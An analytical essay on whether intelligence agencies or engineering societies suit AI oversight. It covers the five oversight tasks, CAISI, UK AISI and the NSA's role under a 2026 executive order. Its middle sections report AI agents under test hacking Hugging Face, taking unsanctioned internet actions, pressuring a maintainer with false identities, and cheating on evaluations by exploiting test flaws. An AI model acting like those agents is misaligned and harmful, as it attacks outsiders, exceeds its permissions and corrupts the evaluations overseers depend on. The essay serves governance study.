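# Whether intelligence agencies or professional engineering bodies are suited to oversee advanced AI development

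## Who has proposed that intelligence agencies or engineering societies oversee AI?

Oversight of advanced AI means that people outside the companies building the most capable systems check what those systems can do and on what terms the companies may develop and release them. Some people want intelligence agencies, such as the US National Security Agency (NSA), to do this, while others look to professional engineering bodies, such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Whether either is suited to the work was long a hypothetical question, but it has become a practical one in the United States. Under Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, the director of the NSA uses a classified benchmark to decide which AI models count as "covered frontier models" (Hickok, 2026, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*). In October, President Trump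 chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a task force that coordinates federal work on AI (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

### Two kinds of body, five tasks

An intelligence agency is a state body that collects secret information and counters foreign spying. Some, including the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, also defend computer networks. Agencies with this dual mission exploit weaknesses in a technology to spy, but must also secure that technology for their own country.

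The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the American intelligence agencies but does not run the NSA's laboratories. Clayton came to the post from law and financial regulation, having been a federal prosecutor in New York and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). His task force includes the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force concentrates on using current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly. Putting an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy is therefore different from having an intelligence agency test models, and a government could do either without the other.

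A professional engineering body is an association of engineers. Some are learned societies, which publish research and hold conferences, some write technical standards, and some are licensing authorities, which decide who may practise and can withdraw that right. IEEE publishes research and writes standards but does not license engineers.

A consensus standard is a technical document agreed on by a committee of interested parties. It is voluntary until a contract or a law requires it. Regulators usually make a privately written standard binding by citing it in a regulation, which is called incorporation by reference. A regulator can also delegate checks to the regulated company's own staff or other private parties, who carry them out on its behalf.

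Oversight consists of five tasks, which are easier to judge separately. If the worry is a model that helps unskilled people break into hospital networks, the first task is to set a requirement, such as that the model must refuse such help. The second is to evaluate the model, perhaps by testing it on a copy of a hospital network. The third is to grant or refuse permission for its release. The fourth is to inspect the developer on site to check whether it guards the model against theft and ran the tests it claims to have run. The fifth, if a hospital's computers go down anyway, is to investigate the failure and penalise whoever was at fault.

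One body may hold several of these tasks. The US road safety agency, for example, both crash-tests cars and sets national safety standards. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) compares this with the less extensive arrangements for AI. But the tasks require different powers and knowledge, and a body that is good at one may be bad at another.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. "Covered frontier model" is a narrower legal term in the executive order for a model whose cyber capabilities pass the classified threshold, so a model that was remarkable only in biology would not qualify. In a pre-release evaluation, an outside body tests a model before the developer releases it.

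Britain and the United States both have civilian AI evaluators alongside their intelligence agencies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of a civilian ministry. Its American counterpart, CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department's standards institute (NIST). CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Its budget is $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of UK AISI's.

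### Regulators without names

Early writers on catastrophic risk from AI called for regulators but said little about who they would be. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed the proposals published by then for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of domains. Some of the writers it covers wanted a government panel, or state agencies like those that regulate older technologies. Three proposals were more specific, and all three concern research rather than products.

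Yampolskiy proposed review boards like the ones that vet medical and social research in universities. A board would decide whether a planned project bore on AGI and, if so, restrict it, with measures ranging from supervision to a complete ban. The jurist Richard Posner wanted a law requiring a federal catastrophic risks assessment board to review research in dangerous areas and forbid any project that posed an undue risk to human survival. Wilson proposed the most detailed scheme, an international treaty. A body of experts would determine whether a line of research gave grounds for a "reasonable level of concern", and if it did, states would have to regulate or suspend the research. The treaty would also create ethical oversight organisations for researchers and separate mechanisms to monitor abuses of dangerous technologies and to oversee scientific publications.

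The boards that Yampolskiy and Posner propose would evaluate and grant permission. Wilson would have experts evaluate and governments set and enforce the rules. Nobody in this part of the survey suggests the NSA or IEEE for any of these roles.

The survey's reasoning nevertheless suggests a role for both kinds of body. A ban on dangerous research works only if someone can detect breaches, and Sotala and Yampolskiy report Shulman's suggestion that early AI systems could search data from mass surveillance and wiretapping to make sure that nobody was building a more advanced one. Agencies that intercept communications are the obvious candidates to run such a system, and the survey cites another author's report that they were investing heavily in AI-assisted analysis of surveillance data. But Sotala and Yampolskiy called large-scale surveillance ethically problematic, doubted that it would win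 political support for the sake of AGI alone, and observed that frontier research tends to need investments large enough to detect by simpler methods.

The survey says that rules may fail if developers follow the letter of the law while privately regarding it as a hindrance. Persuading governments would then not be enough, because the much larger group of people who work in the field would also have to be persuaded. An engineering society is one possible way to do that, though the survey does not suggest it. The survey cautiously supports regulation but leaves open which form would be most effective.

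### A new agency, or an international one

In *Machine intelligence, part 2* (2015), Sam Altman argued that governments should regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. He ruled out existing US agencies and called for a new one because the government had "broken all trust with the tech community" in recent years. He did not say how, but he was likely referring to the NSA surveillance that Edward Snowden had disclosed less than two years earlier.

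Altman's agency would monitor progress by looking around the world for groups that seemed to be training a powerful machine intelligence or getting help from one. It would also have companies show regulators their current capabilities from time to time, without having to disclose how they achieved them. Beyond some checkpoint, it could require safeguards such as development only on computers with no network connection, a human decision before each round of self-improvement, and code review by third parties. Altman doubted that the safeguards would catch anything except accidental errors, and he presented the proposal as the start of a conversation.

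His proposal calls for a new civilian body instead of an intelligence agency or engineering society, but it borrows from both. The new body would search the world for hidden projects, as intelligence agencies do, and would have to learn how or rely on someone who already knows. The proposal also includes third-party code review, which is ordinary engineering practice.

In *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence*, Chidambaram (2017) named IEEE in proposing a regulator under the United Nations. Every AI laboratory would register with the regulator and disclose its facilities, staff and research objectives. A laboratory whose new method surpassed human intelligence, even in a narrow field, would report the result to the regulator before anyone else. It could publish the result or release the code only after independent teams had weighed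 the benefits and risks. The regulator could enter a laboratory to investigate further. If attempts to control a superintelligence failed, the regulator would ban new attempts until it had approved a solution.

That gives the UN body nearly every task of oversight. IEEE, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the International Organization for Standardization would only keep policymakers informed about what the technology can and cannot do, and would have no authority over any laboratory. Chidambaram acknowledges a weakness in the plan, which is that any single nation could overthrow strong UN rules under present conditions. He allows for "soft law" as a more practical course, in which he includes private standards, guidelines and codes of conduct.

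Six years later, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the most powerful systems would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment and levels of security. Projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. As first steps, companies could adopt some of these measures voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them compulsory.

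This covers evaluation, permission and inspection. OpenAI's essay does not say who would write the safety standards the authority would test against, a job that would naturally suit a standards organisation. OpenAI hopes the authority could track computing power and energy use, but says little else about how it would find undeclared projects. Altman's essay and OpenAI's barely discuss investigation after a failure, perhaps because both were written to prevent a disaster that might leave nobody to investigate it.

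### What engineering societies have asked for

Engineering societies have also made proposals, but none of those described below would have a society oversee AI companies. In comments to the federal government, IEEE-USA (2018), the organisation's American policy arm, asked that researchers and other outside parties be free to evaluate and test AI systems. It worried that some readings of computer crime and copyright law made such testing illegal. Under this proposal, anyone with the skill could evaluate a system, including academics and journalists. In a later statement, IEEE-USA listed further policies for consideration: compulsory disclosure by developers, independent audits, and registration and licensing of certain high-risk systems before deployment. This licensing would cover the systems and not the engineers who build them.

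The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers, makes the boldest claim of any of these societies. In comments to NIST, described in NSPE's *AI Advances*, it asked that a licensed engineer or a duly certified individual take part in AI development, with authority to approve or reject a project's process or methodology. That person would work inside the project and answer to a profession as well as an employer. The society itself would have no say over any particular model.

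The academic case for engineering societies rests mostly on their work writing technical standards. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (2024) describes IEEE's standards projects on topics such as transparency, algorithmic bias and fail-safe design, and argues that documents of this kind should form the technical foundation of any policymaking. Legislators would decide what the law requires, using technical content supplied by engineers.

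### What the supporters of intelligence agencies want

Proposals for intelligence agencies vary far more in ambition. *Narrow AI Nanny*, an undated essay on global policing by AI, is at one extreme. It describes a future in which the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower uses specialised AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, then controls anyone, anywhere, who might create an unauthorised AGI. This goes well beyond ordinary oversight, since the service would investigate and police the whole world and nobody could inspect it.

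*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) analyses a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development, and sets out four priorities and seven safety features to reduce the risks. When the state builds the system, the body that sets the requirements and the body that must meet them belong to the same government, so independent checks have to come from within that government.

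In September 2023 the NSA took a more modest first step of its own by announcing an AI Security Center. *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023) describes it as a focal point for best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks. The centre covered AI in US national security systems. Setting rules for the government's own sensitive computers does not by itself give an agency standing to judge products that private companies sell to the public.

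The argument for extending the NSA's reach to private models became public in May 2026, while the administration was debating whether the Commerce Department or the intelligence community should oversee evaluations. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told a conference that the agencies needed early access to advanced models that could be used for hacking or cyberdefence. He said it "would be insane not to do that" and called the NSA the place "where our real computational brains are" (Defense One, *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026). The NSA was already testing Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back from full public release because of its cyber capabilities.

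Himes asked only for early access, which would let an agency evaluate a model but not refuse a release, set conditions or inspect the developer. He also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role. He did not separate two reasons an agency may want a model, to find out how dangerous it is or to use it for hacking. He said the NSA should have "access to the most capable hacking tools". An agency with a dual mission will want access for both reasons. By late August, the NSA's deputy director was saying that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

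Some people wanted neither intelligence agencies nor engineering societies to oversee AI. The campaign group ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) recommended that Congress turn the US AI Safety Institute into a regulator outside the Commerce Department, with power to enforce safety standards on models above certain thresholds of computing power and general capability. A panel of commissioners with staggered terms would lead it, as at many other American regulators. The proposal resembles the new agency Altman suggested ten years earlier, but specifies how the agency would be governed.

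No known proposal combines an intelligence agency and an engineering society in a single scheme. The closest is an October 2026 document in which NIST, the NSA and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, jointly set out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) summarises the document. But NIST is a government institute, not a society governed by its member engineers. A comparison of intelligence agencies and engineering societies therefore has to draw on arguments that their supporters made separately.

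### The two arguments as premises

The case for intelligence agencies comes down to this:

1. The gravest dangers from frontier models are dangers to national security.
2. Part of the evidence about those dangers is secret, and some of it has to remain so.
3. Intelligence agencies employ experts who have the skill to judge this evidence and the clearance to see it.

Clayton stated the first premise in a September 2026 television interview, calling AI a "national security issue", KUNR reports. The premise gained some support in December, after AI companies disclosed discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography now in use. The NSA warned of a "significant threat" from these discoveries and possible advances in quantum computing, but CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* also cites a joint government statement that the recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread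 threat".

The same episode illustrates the second premise. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) points out that the joint statement left out which cryptographic systems were affected. The executive order's classified benchmark has a similar rationale. Hickok, a critic of the order, grants that secrecy prevents adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. As early as 2015, Altman noted a precedent for classifying knowledge that private companies had developed, citing SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. The third premise comes from Himes.

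The case for engineering bodies runs differently:

1. The people who build and test technical systems know best what those systems can do and how they fail.
2. Legislation is too slow to keep up with the technology.
3. Technical standards cross borders, and national law mostly does not.

Chidambaram relies on the first of these when he asks the societies to keep policymakers up to date, as does the engineers' society when it asks for a veto by a qualified person. Chidambaram and Sotala and Yampolskiy agree that law lags behind technology, a tendency the latter two call well known. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that borders matter because a single nation's failure to cooperate might be enough for a catastrophe. They were discussing treaties, so the claim that a voluntary standard could serve some of the same purposes goes beyond their argument.

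Both arguments are incomplete. Even if every premise about the agencies is true, it follows only that they should see the evidence and report on it. The conclusion that they should also grant permission requires a further premise, that whoever sees the evidence ought to decide, but governments often have one office advise and another decide. The engineers' argument has a similar gap. Knowing how systems fail is a good qualification for writing requirements, but it doesn't give engineers the power to enter a company or impose a fine.

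Most of the premises can be tested against evidence, some more than others. Whether frontier models are mainly a security danger depends partly on which harms occur and partly on how one defines security. The practices of October 2026 define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The examples in National Law Review include unauthorised financial transactions and the manipulation of physical machinery. Such incidents need not involve a foreign adversary. Researchers can count them and examine what expertise would have caught them.

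The premise about secret evidence is harder to test, because the people who could settle it are the ones who hold the files. One way around this is to examine older disputes in which governments have since released the documents. The claim about cleared experts assumes that the NSA has skilled staff, which is hardly in doubt, and that skill at breaking and protecting codes leads to sound and disinterested judgement of civilian technology. The second assumption can be checked against several decades of records.

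For engineering bodies, one can check whether the people on the committees that write AI standards train frontier models or only belong to the same profession. Slow legislation is a reason to prefer standards only if standards are quicker, so the dates of both need to be compared. A standard has effect abroad if companies there follow it, and one can observe whether they do.

Evidence cannot settle how much secrecy the public should accept from those who protect it, or whether a private association may fairly write rules for people who never joined it. These questions about authority matter most when an overseer decides what to permit or punish, because it can then stop a company from doing something it wants to do.

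## What must an overseer of frontier AI be able to do?

What an overseer needs depends on which of the five tasks it takes on. Suppose again that a model can help unskilled people break into hospital networks. Whoever writes the requirement has to know how such attacks work and what a developer can realistically prevent. Whoever evaluates the model needs access to it, computers to run it on and a mock hospital network with no connection to a real one. An overseer needs legal authority to refuse a release, or to search the developer's records after a hospital's computers fail. Together the five tasks require eight capacities, though no single task requires all of them.

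| Task | Capacities it needs most |
|---|---|
| Setting requirements | Technical staff, independence, speed, public credibility |
| Evaluating systems | Technical staff, access to models, computing power, contained test facilities, speed |
| Granting or refusing permission | Legal power to stop work, independence, speed, public credibility |
| Inspecting developers | Legal power to demand information, technical staff, independence |
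| Investigating and penalising failures | Legal power to demand information and to punish, technical staff, independence, public credibility |

### The eight capacities

Governments struggle to recruit technical staff, mostly because of pay. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, people who join AI companies straight from a doctorate often earn twice the pay cap that covers almost all federal employees, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. An overseer also needs several kinds of expert. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, point out that testing a model requires machine-learning engineers and specialists in the danger concerned, such as biological weapons, whereas checking a company's procedures is closer to ordinary compliance work.

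Evaluators can have different degrees of access to a model. In a black-box test, the evaluator sends the model inputs and reads the outputs, as a customer would. A white-box test also examines the model's internal workings, and grey-box tests fall in between. Evaluators also ask for versions with reduced safeguards, because a released model may refuse to help with a cyberattack even though it has the skill to do so. Someone who steals a copy of the model or finds a way around the refusals could use that skill.

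All this takes computing power, though much less than building a model does. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that evaluation research needs millions of dollars of computing a year, while building an industry-scale model can cost tens or hundreds of millions. UK AISI found that raising the limit on computing for AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task over many steps) changed both their measured capability and how fast frontier capabilities appeared to advance. An overseer without enough computing power is therefore likely to underestimate what a model could do for a well-funded attacker.

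A contained test facility lets an evaluator run a dangerous model without giving it access to anyone else's computers. Legal power means being able to demand information, stop work and punish failures. An overseer that cannot demand information learns only what the developer agrees to show. If it cannot stop work, it may find that a model is dangerous but be unable to prevent its release. If it cannot punish, a developer that ignores its rules may face no penalty.

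An overseer must be independent of both developers and politicians. Stein and colleagues note that auditors whom a company selects and pays have a reason to be lenient, because they want to be hired again. Public funding removes that problem but leaves the overseer dependent on whoever sets its budget and appoints its director.

An overseer must work quickly because its findings go out of date. UK AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, so an assessment that takes a year may describe a model that few people still use. Creating a new institution can take even longer. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to fund a national AI laboratory, run by an outside organisation and free of federal pay rules, but recent laboratories of that type took about 18 months to set up.

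Finally, an overseer must be credible to the public. Few outsiders can repeat a test on an unreleased model, so companies and the public must largely trust the result. Publishing methods and findings makes it easier for them to do so.

Some of these capacities conflict. The people who know most about frontier models have often worked for a developer, so a strict rule on independence leaves fewer people to recruit. Publication makes a verdict more credible, but Stein and colleagues mention a concern that sensitive test results could end up in the training data for later models.

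### How nine other industries divide the work

Stein and colleagues compared auditing in nine fields, nearly all of them American, to work out which parts of AI auditing governments should do themselves. The fields include airliner certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, medical software, company accounts and radio devices. They split each audit into three steps (developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it) and recorded whether public bodies or private firms carried out each step.

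They then scored each industry on conditions that might explain the division of labour. They used rough measures: salaries for how rare the auditors' skills are, news search results for public concern, and the classification level of government documents for how sensitive the information is. They measured market concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and n equal firms score 10,000/n. Nuclear power scores 1,500, about the same as six or seven equal firms, which the paper counts as high.

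Failures in nuclear cybersecurity could also be catastrophic, and the field depends on restricted information. Public bodies collect the evidence together with the plants' staff and judge it themselves. Radio devices, by contrast, are numerous and do little harm, so private auditors collect and judge the evidence while the government only checks the auditors.

From this pattern, Stein and colleagues derive a three-step rule for policymakers:

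1. Ask how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical if failure could badly harm outsiders, if the risks are poorly understood, if checking a company's claims is expensive, or if the information is sensitive. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor whom a public body appoints.
2. If the audit is less critical, ask who has the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently, or could build them. A large volume of audits favours private firms.
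3. Choose the type of auditor that fits the answers.

Under this rule, public bodies would run the grey-box and white-box AI tests that bear on critical risks such as national security. Private evaluators under public supervision could run most black-box tests and audit a developer's management and security. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees for auditing, though they call their capacity figures rough approximations.

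Stein and colleagues compare who audits in different regimes, but they do not measure whether the audits work. They acknowledge this, and also that politics and history shaped the regimes they studied. Their comparison is therefore weaker evidence for what governments should do than for what they usually do. The paper also leaves out enforcement, so it offers little guidance on permission or penalties. Stein and colleagues do not choose between kinds of public body either. They have AI safety institutes in mind, but their argument from sensitive information would support using an intelligence agency equally well.

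It also implies a role for engineering bodies, although it does not discuss them as candidates. Under the first step, a developer may choose its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the test procedure is standardised. A good technical standard could therefore allow private auditors to run a test that the state would otherwise run.

In 2024, Stein and colleagues wrote that public bodies did little auditing of advanced AI and that it was unclear how critical such auditing was. Official evaluators have since tested dozens of models. The larger change is that by 2026, AI agents were breaking into outsiders' systems while being tested. A security audit in the 2024 scheme checks for the reverse, whether outsiders can get at a developer's software and data. The paper's four criteria measure how dangerous the technology is and how hard it is to check, but none of them covers the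 danger that a test poses to outsiders.

### Harm before release

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated separately. It reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the evaluation scored them.

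An official evaluator had its own incident later that month. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber evaluation across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code, and UK AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

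Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The actions occurred in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%) and 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (about 3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

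UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to find out the most the models could do. It had also set the task up wrongly in some runs, so the agents believed they could not solve it within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where the task was set up properly. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

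The next day, according to CyberScoop, a misconfigured test at the private evaluator Irregular let OpenAI models onto the public internet, where they broke into a real site that they mistook for part of the exercise. Within one month, tests run by a developer, a government institute and a private evaluator had all reached outsiders.

A review at release would not have prevented any of these incidents. The attack on Hugging Face came during testing, before release, and UK AISI's agents ran in a configuration that nobody sells. To prevent such incidents, an overseer needs authority over training and testing inside the company, including the power to inspect test facilities and stop a run. The practices that NIST issued with the NSA and CISA in October cover incidents at this stage, but they are voluntary.

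The agents behaved this way under artificial conditions, which may reveal little about ordinary use. UK AISI says that its own design choices helped cause the behaviour, and that it does not know when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. But evaluators have good reason to remove safeguards and give agents realistic tools, because a more restricted test may miss what a determined attacker could do. Better containment can reduce the risk. UK AISI now requires a positive reason for allowing internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an agent while it runs.

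In September it studied similar behaviour entirely in simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At least some of this work can therefore be done without endangering strangers.

The incidents also raise the question of who inspects the evaluator. UK AISI itself found the problem, published its account and said it would ask METR for an independent review. No law required it to take any of these steps.

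### Why the same test can give three answers

Even a well-contained test can leave an overseer unsure what it has measured. METR reports a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR published a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol that could be 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how one scored attempts in which the model cheated by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the work.

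There is a case for each scoring method. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure makes sense because the model has not shown that it can do the task. But finding the flaw may have taken considerable skill, and in cybersecurity that skill is part of what evaluators want to measure. If a law applied to models with a time horizon above 40 hours, it would cover GPT-5.6 Sol under two of the three figures but not the third.

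UK AISI has had the same problem as METR, and in July it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An overseer therefore needs staff who read what the agents did as well as add up the scores, and it has to decide in advance how to score cheating. Outsiders can at least see how much a verdict depends on the scoring rules if those rules are public, but not if the benchmark is classified, as the NSA's is.

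### CAISI: good access, little power

CAISI has good access to models. It works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the spring of 2026, some of them on unreleased advanced models, and that developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

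However, the agreements are voluntary. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that neither the companies nor the rest of the government has any legal duty to act on CAISI's findings. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI is part of that department and seems to have tested the model in question only days before it went offline, but its evaluations apparently had little influence on the decision. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff and the treasury secretary. The federal government can evidently stop a model, but the people with that power don't have to consult those who tested it.

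CAISI is also short of money. It has a $10 million appropriation and a $10 million loan spread over two years, which brings its funding for 2026 to about $15 million. Its staff still have a strong reputation. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make models do what their developers intend.

CAISI is weakest on independence. In April 2026, the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that officials had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. A recent job at a developer can be a conflict of interest, and a government might reasonably exclude people for that reason. But Christiano was not removed over his years at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that people attributed Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility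 to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director.

Control has since moved closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre's officials had been asked by November to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead the centre to soften its findings to benefit the industry. Others expect the change to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which is plausible given how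 little attention CAISI received in June.

Its credibility has suffered too. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The ban was evidently incomplete, since the centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, and in July CAISI and UK AISI published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, also from China. CAISI seems to have stopped publishing assessments of American models, such as the pre-release tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models that it and UK AISI published jointly in 2024.

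The two changes of name reflect a change of purpose. When the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, the Commerce Department gave it a stronger focus on the potential of commercial AI, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). Since the second renaming, its official duties have included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping ensure American dominance of international standards. A body with those duties has a reason to want American models to look good, however good its tests are.

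Congress could remedy some of this. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to establish the centre in law, which would make it harder for an administration to abolish. The bill would also raise the centre's funding to $20 million, according to Transformer, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST and give it more authority. A separate draft would authorise $100 million. Some legislators have considered placing the centre in a different department, because the Commerce Department exists to promote business and may not welcome findings that hold a product back.

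### UK AISI: more money, more influence, no more power

According to Transformer, UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press puts the funding ratio at eight to one, but it leaves out CAISI's loan. By either count, UK AISI's budget is between $80 million and $90 million a year.

UK AISI sits in a civilian ministry but has close ties to intelligence. In September 2025, the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ as the institute's interim director. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that defends networks, on how defenders can use advanced AI. Britain has brought intelligence expertise into a civilian evaluator without putting an intelligence agency in charge of it. The institute's independence from politicians is less certain, because its chief technology officer, Jade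 Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Her dual role helps the institute's findings reach the top of government, but it could make unwelcome findings awkward to publish.

UK AISI does publish a great deal. In 2026, it released cyber evaluations of several leading models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step simulated attacks. It also found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

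Developers seem to use UK AISI's work. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none from CAISI. The comparison may be unfair to CAISI, because it does some of its testing in classified settings and developers could not publish those results. The vulnerabilities listed are still good evidence that a civilian institute can find faults that matter to the companies.

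However, UK AISI has no more legal power than CAISI. It cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or delay a release, and it can switch off safeguards only because developers let it. Since the July incidents, OpenAI has been reviewing how it handles outside testing, including how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The review is sensible given what happened, but as long as access remains voluntary, the company being evaluated helps decide how thorough the evaluation can be.

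## How does the NSA's review of American AI models work?

The NSA has no more legal power over AI developers than CAISI or UK AISI has, but Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director decide which models the government should examine before other outsiders get them. The NSA got this role after a month of argument within the Trump administration, and that argument also shaped the terms of the review.

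### How the NSA got the job

The argument started in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos, which the company called "far ahead" of other models in cybersecurity. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that alarm among governments, banks and utilities helped prompt the White House to consider a formal review of new models. Until then, the administration had taken a light-touch approach to AI.

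Officials were weighing several plans. One would have had the Pentagon lead safety testing only for AI that federal, state and local governments deploy, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The national cyber director, who advises the president on computer security, instead suggested a centre for evaluating new models within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The administration also briefly considered licensing the most powerful models, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

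The Commerce Department already had an evaluator, CAISI, which announced new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May and removed the announcement from its website three days later. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the reason was "sensitivity" at the White House. The *Post*'s account, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku), describes a dispute between Commerce officials and national security aides. Opponents of regulation also had influence. In the week CAISI removed its announcement, Politico reported that the administration was considering a government vetting process, and then that it was distancing itself from tighter regulation.

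Uren thought the national cyber director's proposal made a lot of sense because the intelligence agencies know a great deal about cybersecurity and AI. But he did not want them to be solely responsible for assessing models. He pointed out that AI companies also worry that a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, which are outside the NSA's expertise.

In late May, the White House invited AI executives to a signing and then abruptly postponed it. The order Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical to the postponed draft, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, while the signed order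 allows up to 30. The signed order also adds the commerce secretary to the officials whom the drafters of the new process must consult.

The security side therefore won the main decision, while Commerce gained a right to be heard and developers got a shorter wait. The order does not include the proposed centre or mention the Director of National Intelligence.

### What the order says

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the director of the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA) to design the review. They had 60 days, until 1 August. They had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the national cyber director), the president's science and technology adviser, and the commerce secretary (through the head of NIST).

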